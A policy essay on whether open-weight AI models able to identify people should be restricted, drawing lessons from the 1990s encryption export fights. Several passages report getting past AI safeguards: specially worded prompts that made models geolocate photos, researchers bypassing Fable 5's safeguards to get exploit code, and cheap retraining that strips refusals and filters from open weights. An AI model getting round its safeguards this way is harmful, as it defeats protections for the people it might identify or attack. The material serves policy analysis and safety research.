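Most of the cases in the table below come from Hill's talk at UVA Law. The exceptions are the Minneapolis case and an assault that *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites as a warning about photo geolocation.

| What happened | Tool | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| A man looked up the real names of women in pornography, then searched for naked photos of women he knew | PimEyes, a public face-search site | Closed commercial service |
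| Police arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and he spent about a week in jail | Clearview | Closed commercial service |
| Moscow police officers sold reports of where people had been over the past month | City cameras with face recognition | Government system, underlying code not named |
| Moscow police ticketed anti-war protesters at home the day after they protested | City cameras with face recognition | Government system, underlying code not named |
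| Strangers harassed two men named Steve Grove | Grok | Closed commercial service |
| A man worked out where a Japanese pop idol lived from her selfies and assaulted her | None named | Not applicable |

None of these cases is known to have involved an openly released model directly, although Clearview started with open code. Closed services have clearly done serious harm without an open model. But the record probably undercounts private use of open models, because such use leaves no company logs.

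PimEyes tells subscribers to search only for their own faces, but Hill found no technical barrier to searching for anyone else. A subscription costs $30 a month for 25 searches a day, or about 4 cents a search, so an open model would save a stalker little money. Its main attraction would be secrecy. PimEyes now lets people remove themselves from its results, and a legal settlement stopped Clearview from selling its face database to private buyers, but neither remedy would affect a copy of a model and gallery on someone's own computer.

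Reid's arrest shows how a face search can mislead an investigation that seems careful. A search of billions of photos is designed to find the person who looks most like the suspect. If police then show that person to an eyewitness, the witness may agree because the resemblance is strong, so the agreement adds little evidence. Reid also had many Facebook friends in New Orleans, which seemed to confirm the match.

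Hill knew of about half a dozen such arrests in the United States, and said in 2023 that everyone known to have been wrongly arrested was Black. Better training data has since reduced the technology's errors. Greater accuracy would prevent wrongful arrests like Reid's, but it would also make it easier to find protesters in Moscow.

### How far people can hide

Some US states let residents ask Clearview to delete their data, but fewer than 1,000 Californians did so in two years. Ordinary disguises don't reliably prevent identification. PimEyes recognised one of Hill's colleagues in a Covid mask and another in glasses and a hat.

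Image cloaking alters a photo so that it looks much the same to people but misleads AI models. Earlier cloaks changed individual pixels. If the changes were too small to notice, they often failed against commercial models, and stronger changes left visible marks. Wang and colleagues tried to hide a photo's location in another way:

1. An image-generating model turns the photo into a compressed internal description.
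2. As the model rebuilds the photo, the software adjusts the description to mislead GeoCLIP, a model that links pictures to GPS coordinates.
3. The finished photo looks almost the same, but other models misread its location as well.

The researchers tested the cloak on five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It cut the share of photos the models could place within 1 km to below 5 percent, and it still worked after common edits and attempts to clean the image. Hiding the country often required visible changes, such as replacing revealing textures and objects. The models' refusals gave little protection, because specially worded prompts got them to answer every time.

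Cryptographers could estimate how long a key had to be to withstand future computers, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a cloaked photo, since an attacker can save it and try again with every new model. An attacker could also fine-tune an open-weight model on cloaked photos until the cloaking stopped working. Cloaking also doesn't protect uncloaked photos already online or pictures that other people take.

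Rewriting text is harder still, because the facts in a post can identify its author whatever the style. In the Hacker News experiment by Lermen and colleagues, user summaries without names and links still contained details such as employers and interests. Careful writers could remove those too, but they would often have to cut the experience that made the post worth reading. The researchers also cite evidence that even sophisticated rewriting tools leave clues to a person's identity.

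### Private use, scrutiny and power over strangers

Advocates of openness may want people to be able to use a model in private, scrutinise the powerful, or identify strangers. The encryption precedent supports private use most directly. Gladstein's dissident, like Zimmermann's users, wants to work without a company or government watching. A general-purpose open model can allow this even if it is poor at recognising faces.

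The encryption precedent gives weaker support to using open identification models to scrutinize the powerful. Human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses, but they could not use it to identify who had committed the abuses. Opponents of key escrow did distrust government privileges that citizens lacked, and the same distrust applies to an agency that searches the public's faces while hiding its own agents' names. But whether open face search would correct that imbalance depends on who has the better collections of identified faces and who is harmed by mistaken matches, and neither can be determined from the history of encryption.

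The precedent of the 1990s encryption debates does not support giving people power over strangers. Zimmermann objected to driftnet surveillance, and letting everyone conduct it would not restore the privacy he wanted to protect. Hill gives an example from the civil rights era, when Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, which campaigned for Black Americans' rights. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not have them. Encryption could have protected the NAACP's files, but with face search, officials could have photographed people arriving at meetings and made their own list.

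## Whether release can be prevented or delayed

Whether strangers should have face search matters less if nobody can keep it from them. In the 1990s, the argument that controls on encryption were futile depended on four facts: researchers had published the mathematics, the programs were small, programmers in many countries wrote them, and they ran on ordinary computers. AI models share these features to very different degrees.

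### Four conditions for futility

The largest open-weight models are much harder to store and run than a program on a floppy disk. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators (specialised AI chips). By contrast, ResNet-100, a network that many face-recognition developers use, runs on a laptop and has about 65 million weights, which fill 260 megabytes at four bytes each.

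| Condition | 1990s encryption software | Largest general-purpose models | Face-recognition models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Partly: designs are often public, but companies keep many training details secret | Yes, often with working code |
| Small files | Yes | No, though anyone with enough storage can copy them | Yes |
| Many suppliers | Yes, in dozens of countries | No, a few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Yes, including universities |
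| Ordinary hardware | Yes | No, except for smaller versions | Yes |

The futility argument is therefore weakest for the models that worry governments most, and strongest for specialised models that get much less attention. This difference can shrink after a release, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 along with six smaller models trained to imitate it, some of which needed far less hardware.

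Encryption also met a fifth condition, because a person can encrypt a file without data about anyone else. Its defenders rarely had to mention this. A face-recognition developer, by contrast, needs millions of labelled pictures for training, and anyone who runs a search needs a gallery of known faces to compare against.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has once used export controls to cut off access to AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying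 Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The ban on unlicensed use by foreign nationals applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts how David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the government's position. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that it had refused, and that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaw was narrow and revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

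Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this result. If the result is right, the order blocked an ability that people could already download, though it also blocked any abilities that only Mythos 5 had.

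On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order by letting a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and letting Anthropic's foreign staff return to work on it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security problems and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but refused more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

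Competitors used the interruption to advertise. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use, and promoted it as a model without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call all three announcements responses to the order. Only the timing and marketing could have been responses, since a leading model can't be trained that quickly. But customers who had lost access without warning now had a reason to want their own copies of a model's weights.

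The order showed that a government can control access to hosted models within hours. It did not test whether a government can control published weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would have arrived three days later, when the company could no longer cut off access. Nor could the company have made users install a better filter afterwards.

### Three things an export rule could control

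Rozenshtein says such an order could target the weights, the dangerous content a model produces, or any use of the running model. Export law fits weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a rule about them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. Export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a rule about outputs might cover instructions for a cyberattack, but it would be harder to apply to the name of a stranger the model identifies.

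Export controls are most doubtful when they target use of the model. The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code, so the developer has not released the technology. The department would probably reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access.

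The same regulations exempt software that is already widely available. This exemption seems to suit downloadable weights even better than a hosted service. A government that wanted to stop an open release would therefore have to act before publication, and in the United States it would also face free-speech objections.

### Control category 4E091

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded published weights when it created category 4E091, its control on model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination. BIS reasoned that the weights are the part worth protecting because a model's design is often public or easy to reconstruct.

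The control's threshold of 10^26 training operations could rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the category also excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt from the control. The exclusion worked like an automatic test of foreign availability, which the 1996 encryption rules had left out.

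BIS listed mass surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but its threshold was far too high to reach the models that recognise faces best. Suppose a developer trains a ResNet-100 network on 42 million pictures and goes through them 20 times. Processing one picture takes about 24 billion operations, and training takes roughly three times as many because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights:

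42 million × 20 × 3 × 24 billion ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations

That is less than a millionth of the threshold, so the category would not have covered the model even if its developer had kept the weights secret.

The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The category was still in the regulations at the time of the Anthropic order, although some accounts of the order say that the government had already rescinded it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, concluded on 12 May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still be liable for breaking it. The department formally repealed the rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The category gives no evidence about whether a control on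 weights would work, because officials never tried to enforce it.

### Chinese models and the size of the lag

The 1990s surveys found hundreds of foreign encryption products. A determined buyer could find a substitute among them, but most computer users never saw them. Chinese open-weight models come from far fewer producers, but ordinary customers already use them, and the OpenRouter figures suggest that they have many more users than the foreign encryption products did.

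Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Commey, who reports both figures, cautions that they come from one evaluator and one field, cybersecurity, and that the evidence on longer tasks comes from only a few tests.

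The lag also depends on how hard the task is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through one of 41 known flaws | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
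| Completing that attack | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what each model can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. A model that is half a year behind on average may still be unable to do the hardest tasks. Similarly, open models were close behind closed ones at identifying the region where a photo was taken, but far behind at identifying the street.

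Foreign supply is also less secure than it was for encryption. A competent programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from published research, so no government could shut off the supply. Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and most of those that release their models openly are subject to the Chinese government. Uren reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge against losing access, but warn that it is more politically exposed than people assume. If Washington and Beijing both restricted new releases, the lag could grow again, though neither could withdraw the models already in circulation.

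The argument that restricting release is futile depends, for the largest models, on what a few companies and two governments will choose to do, and they may change their minds. For face-recognition models, it depends much more on the technology itself.

### Chips as a point of control

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at some points in the supply chain. The most obvious candidate is the supply of advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. BIS (2026) explained that customers had been able to get around the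 limits on shipping chips by renting them remotely.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls have already failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. The gap did narrow, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. They also think the controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. If so, the controls helped cause the open releases that now make restricting models look futile.

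Commey argues more narrowly that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. The controls can also make a published model harder to run. A small hospital can download Kimi K3 but may not have the 64 accelerators to run it. A state security agency could probably get them, so expensive hardware may hold back defenders more than the most powerful users.

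None of this does much about small specialised models. The training run in the example above needed about 6 × 10^19 operations. A good consumer graphics card might manage 50 trillion operations a second in practice:

6 × 10^19 ÷ 50 trillion = 1.2 million seconds, or about two weeks

A rule strict enough to prevent that would have to cover the graphics cards people buy for video games. Fine-tuning an existing open model to work out where photographs were taken or compare writing styles also takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch.

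### Face collections that outlived their withdrawal

Developers' attempts to withdraw face data suggest what would happen if they tried to recall model weights. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web without asking them. It was meant for research on recognising celebrities, but it included journalists, academics and activists. Microsoft took the collection down in 2019 after the *Financial Times* reported on it.

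By the time the original collection was withdrawn, other people had copies. Researchers had also made cleaned-up versions under different names, which stayed online. In a 2021 study of about a thousand papers, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that researchers kept using withdrawn collections, often through such versions. InsightFace, an open-source project, published face-recognition models trained on cleaned-up copies of MS-Celeb-1M, and deleting the pictures did not affect those models.

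Microsoft removed its own copy but did not pursue anyone else's, so a court order with penalties might have achieved more. The withdrawal may also have discouraged some universities and companies that care about their reputations, but they are not the users it is most important to stop. The weights of a face-recognition model would be even harder to recall, because the file is much smaller than the millions of pictures used to train the model.

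### What a delay is worth

A control that eventually fails can still do some good. The 1990s export limits probably gave intelligence agencies several extra years of readable traffic. If withholding a model keeps a stalker from finding someone who has just fled an abusive partner, and she is safe by the time the model gets out, the delay has protected her. A delay does less for people who remain at risk. Photographs and posts stay online, so a government can search ten years of them once a model is released.

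The cost is that a delay also holds back people who would use the model well. Commey's mathematical model tries to weigh the two. It scores each release policy by its total effect on society over time:

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) × [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the flow of ordinary benefits at time *t*, such as privacy and competition, and *H* is the flow of harm. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to effects further in the future. *I* is a one-time, irreversible loss, which is larger for open weights because no one can recall them. Harm depends on how far attackers' capabilities exceed defenders' and on misuse by opportunists who would have had no other source.

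The model's main conclusion is that a restriction favours sophisticated adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Release may still be worse, because it also equips opportunists. With Commey's baseline assumptions, the best policy was to give selected defenders access for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards came a close second, permanent control third, and release with minimal restrictions last.

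Commey then varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted release in 6.8 percent. These shares are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent control was best in 32.3 percent of combinations when he let the assumptions vary more widely, and in 7.7 percent when he let them vary less. It was best in 2.5 percent of the cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent of those in the highest.

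The value of a head start depends on three numbers. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the public release comes after τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before both the adversary and the release is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 and μ at 2.5, which means a selected defender takes about five months on average. With a two-year delay, the chance of finishing in time is 72 percent. Protecting people from identification could take much longer than repairing software, because websites would have to stop bulk copying, apps would have to change their defaults, and millions of people would have to remove or separate old accounts. If that took five years on average, μ would be 0.2, and the chance of finishing in time with the same delay would be 16 percent.

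Delaying the release of a model that can identify people would need a specific plan for using the time. The developer could let pseudonymous writers test whether the model recognises them, or warn shelters and human rights groups which kinds of photographs now reveal where they were taken. Legislators could pass rules on galleries, the collections of known faces that a photograph is matched against. If nobody does any of this, the delay still prevents some harm while it lasts, but people are no better prepared when it ends.

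Commey also considers a state that already has an equivalent model. In that case, withholding the weights does not reduce what the state can do, and is worthwhile only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh the benefits it blocks. Most police forces that want face search already have access to an equivalent model. The main reason to withhold an identification model is therefore to keep it from stalkers, employers and other people who lack such access.

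The case for delaying release mostly no longer applies to face recognition, because good models are already public and PimEyes sells searches for a few cents each. A delay could still matter for abilities that open-weight models lack, such as identifying the street shown in an ordinary photograph or the author of a single text. But if hosted models perform the same task for anyone who pays, withholding the weights protects people only to the extent that the hosts refuse requests or keep records that deter abuse.

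### Galleries as a point of control

Face search depends on a gallery of pictures, so restricting the pictures might work where restricting the model fails. By 2030, a gallery collected in 2026 will lack new accounts, new addresses and most people who were children in 2026, even though a model from 2026 will still be able to compare faces. An operator therefore has to keep collecting pictures, which gives websites and regulators repeated chances to interfere. Separate rules on surveillance exports can also apply to companies that sell complete systems.

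A company that holds data can sometimes remove a means of identification on its own. Google did this by moving its users' location history onto their own phones, which didn't require anyone to recall software. Venmo could similarly have hindered Clearview's founder by keeping profile pictures private.

Once somebody has compiled a gallery, however, it is almost as easy to copy as a model. The searcher doesn't need to keep the pictures themselves, only the vector for each face and a name or link. If a vector has 512 numbers of four bytes each, it takes up about 2 kilobytes:

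10 million faces × 2 kilobytes = 20 gigabytes

That fits on a cheap memory stick. Clearview's 40 billion faces would need about 80 terabytes, which a small company could store. Rules on galleries are therefore most likely to work if they apply when the data is collected, before it spreads. They can do little about small galleries. An employer has photographs of its staff, and a stalker who wants to know whether a woman appears in pictures from a public event needs only one photograph of her.

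Control over galleries also protects some people better than others. It does nothing against governments that already hold licence photos and mug shots. For pseudonymous writers, the gallery may be the open web, which legislators can't close without closing it to ordinary readers. If a model learns during training to recognise writers, the data has to be controlled beforehand. A vision-language model may need no gallery to identify where a photograph was taken, so controls on data about people wouldn't cover it.

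## Whether a technical compromise is possible

Controls on galleries would matter less if developers could publish models that write, translate and describe pictures but cannot identify people. In the 1990s, opponents of key escrow argued that encryption allowed no safe compromise between private use and government access, and Coin Center extends that view to AI. But only some of the engineering reasons for that view apply to AI models.

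### The escrow argument in three steps

The cryptographers' 1997 case against key recovery rested on three premises:

1. To let the authorities read encrypted data without the user's help, someone must store a secret that unlocks it, or engineers must build in a weakness.
2. Other people can steal or abuse the secret, or find the weakness.
3. Nearly everyone uses the same system, so all of them become less secure, including people the police have no interest in.

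Encryption locks out everyone without the key, including the police, so giving the police access requires a stored secret that lets them in. A developer can leave an ability out of a model without storing any such secret. The omission also doesn't expose users' own files, so it doesn't make every user less secure in the way that key recovery would.

The risk of theft and abuse applies to anything a developer holds back, such as the full version of a model or the records of a search service, whether or not encryption is involved.

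Clipper also had a practical weakness that matters more for AI. It had to work inside equipment owned by the people it was meant to constrain, and Blaze showed that these owners could forge its access field, even though the government had sealed the cipher inside a tamper-resistant chip. A downloaded model has no such protection, so whoever has the file can change any number in it.

The table compares five ways to limit what a model can do.

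| Safeguard | How it works | How people get around it | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines certain requests | They retrain the published weights | Nothing |
| Leaving material out | The model never learns the subject | They retrain it on the missing material or supply the facts themselves | Nothing |
| Separable modules | The developer cuts part of the model out before publishing the rest | The same ways | The missing part, if the developer keeps it |
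| Hosted access | The developer runs the sensitive function on its own servers | They pose as approved users or find another supplier | The gallery, search records and passwords |
| Staged release | Approved groups get the model before the public does | They wait, or use a rival model | The unpublished weights |

### Why refusals weaken after publication

When a hosted model declines to name a stranger, the developer's filters and monitoring back up the refusal. A person who runs their own copy can bypass all of these safeguards. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that users of the open image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

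A trained refusal remains in the weights when a model is released, but it mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. More training can undo this change. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose all knowledge of a subject. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

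Henderson and colleagues proposed making models harder to retrain for harmful uses. One misuse they wanted to block was an oppressive government using a language model to identify dissidents. In a small experiment, they trained a model that could still classify people's professions but largely resisted retraining to identify their gender. Two years later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several hundred steps of retraining or fewer could consistently undo the existing techniques for resisting it.

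### Leaving material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models by removing text related to biological threats before training. The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of the main training text. In a milder version, a second AI model checked the documents flagged in the text for the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

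The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did as well as before on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But that is still very little compared with the original training:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this filter would cost less than $100 for an attacker who had the right text and knew how to retrain a model. They also trained specialised models that predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This selectively weakened the models' performance on viral proteins, with a greater effect in larger models. Retraining on the missing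 proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took between $47 and $79 of computing time.

Even this modest durability is disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may reflect the particular way the weights are represented rather than the missing knowledge.

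Filtering would probably be easier to undo for identification than for biology, because the data needed is easier to find. Someone who wants to restore dangerous biological knowledge has to find suitable text, which may be scarce. For identification, copies of Microsoft's withdrawn face collection still circulate, and Flickr users have published huge numbers of photographs labeled with where they were taken.

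A user may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous facts if someone supplied them with the question, for example through a search tool. Other safeguards reduced this problem, but none of those tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with looked-up facts. A face gallery also comes from outside the model, so filtering would not stop anyone from searching one.

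### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering gives every user the same limited model. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument", because a developer who wants a fuller version for a vetted laboratory has to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, describe a way to get several versions from one training run:

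1. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model.
2. When the training text concerns virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from it only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer can switch off or delete the virology module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

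The group tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a subject's module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, and it resisted light retraining about as well. The pattern held in models with up to 5 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have.

The modular method also worked better than filtering when labelling was poor. With only half of the training text labelled, filtering left a model with as much knowledge of the excluded subjects as an ordinary model has after 85 percent of its training, compared with 60 percent for the modular model. This could help limit a model's ability to identify people, since few photographs or posts are labelled as useful for that purpose.

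However, modules bring back part of the escrow problem. In one experiment, each module had 49.2 million weights, which would take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes each, and switching a module back on fully restored the ability. If a developer published the shared part and kept the module for approved customers, a leak of that small file could restore the ability in every public copy. The leaked module would resemble a master key, although it would not open anyone's messages. Deleting the module would avoid this danger, but the developer could then no longer offer the ability to approved customers.

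### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

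The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
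| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept most of its improvement over Kimi K3:

(81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%

This is a weaker test of filtering than the biology experiment, because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. The result also suggests that much of the model's security skill came from its programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

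### Whether identification can be left out

A general-purpose model can identify a person by recognising them from training, as it might recognise an actor's face or a prolific writer's style, or by working out who they are from clues.

Leaving material out of the training data should work best against recognition from memory. A model can hardly learn to name a face it has never seen with a name, so a developer could delete names from captions or blur faces. The evidence on writing fits this, since Claude Opus 5.5 could not name writers it had not learned about.

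But removing these memories would protect few people from a determined search. Most private individuals are not famous enough for a model to have memorized their faces, and an operator can still try to identify people by supplying a gallery or letting the model search the web. In Wen and Li's test, web search more than tripled the share of interviewees whom Kimi K3 confidently named.

Reasoning from clues is much harder to remove. To locate a photograph, a model reads signs, recognises buildings and plants, and recalls geography, all of which a tourist's translation app also needs to do. Lermen and colleagues unmasked forum users by summarising, searching and comparing. Similarly, CTC Sentinel (2026) observes that a system able to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. A developer can at least list the dangerous topics in chemistry, but no comparable list exists for the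 details that give a person away, which might be a job, a dog's name or the view from a window.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Researchers have also not established which training material produces which abilities, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Models learned to identify where photographs were taken without being trained for that task.

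Removing only some of the training data might still be worthwhile. A developer could leave out photographs tagged with exact coordinates, hoping to produce a model that recognises countries but not streets. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models showed roughly this pattern in a 2025 test by Grainge and colleagues, placing at most 0.2 percent of pictures within 1 km but naming the right country 29.5 percent of the time.

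The test does not show why. Google might have filtered the data or trained the models to avoid precise answers, or the models might have struggled with the required format. The researchers noted only that the models consistently failed to give direct geographic predictions. Two Gemma models of different sizes had identical scores on every measure, which would be unlikely if the scores reflected what each had learned. A version of Meta's Llama scored zero on one set of pictures and 14.8 percent on another, so a zero does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability.

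None of this applies to specialised face-recognition models. Comparing faces is all they do, so removing the ability would leave nothing to publish.

### Hosted search and staged release

A developer could publish a general model but offer face search only on its own servers, to vetted users such as child-abuse investigators. This would preserve some of the benefits of face search and create search records that might expose a stalker.

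Much of the escrow argument applies to such a service. The gallery and the search records are stored secrets that concentrate information about millions of people in one place. Employees could sell access, and a thief with an investigator's password could search for anyone. The operator might also abuse its position, as Clearview did when it set an alert on Kashmir Hill's face.

Staged release restricts access to a model only for a time, so it does not depend on a permanent secret. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so that they could secure their software, and Axios reported that rivals might have similar models within 6 to 18 months. A developer that had left out a model's ability to identify people could use such a period to let outsiders try to restore it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing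 models against realistic tampering as an unsolved problem.

### Whom an omission binds

The cryptographers' warning about master keys therefore applies to hosted search and to modules that a developer keeps, but not to an ability that a developer leaves out. NIST conceded in the 1990s that people determined to avoid surveillance would buy a device without escrow, and that lesson is more relevant to omissions. People who want an ability that one developer has left out can likewise use another developer's model.

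Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). That principle limits what one company releases but doesn't affect the models already available. A hacker who chose a model by Moonshot's own test results would have downloaded DeepSeek's instead. Similarly, face-recognition models with nothing left out are already public.

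Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has left anything out of its training data. Stella Biderman, who worked on the biology experiment, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies could certainly filter their data but were "incredibly secretive" about whether they did. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

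Governments could require developers to leave some capabilities out of their models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. But a government that uses face recognition to find protesters has little reason to demand that its own developers leave that capability out.

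## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If Congress required a licence to publish AI models that can identify people, developers could challenge the law under the First Amendment. Supporters of open weights often assume that the encryption cases of the 1990s settled the matter in their favour. Gomes, for example, writes that long-established protections for code as speech create real constitutional barriers to restricting weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over open models.

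The encryption cases did not establish that publishing weights is protected speech. Each federal appeals court covers one region, called a circuit, and only the Supreme Court can bind them all. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

### What the encryption cases decided

Philip Karn sued after the State Department let him export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected his free-speech claim, reasoning that the government objected to what the disk could do and not to the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back the next year without ruling on that claim.

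Daniel Bernstein had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department required him to get a licence for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein called this a prior restraint, a rule that blocks publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

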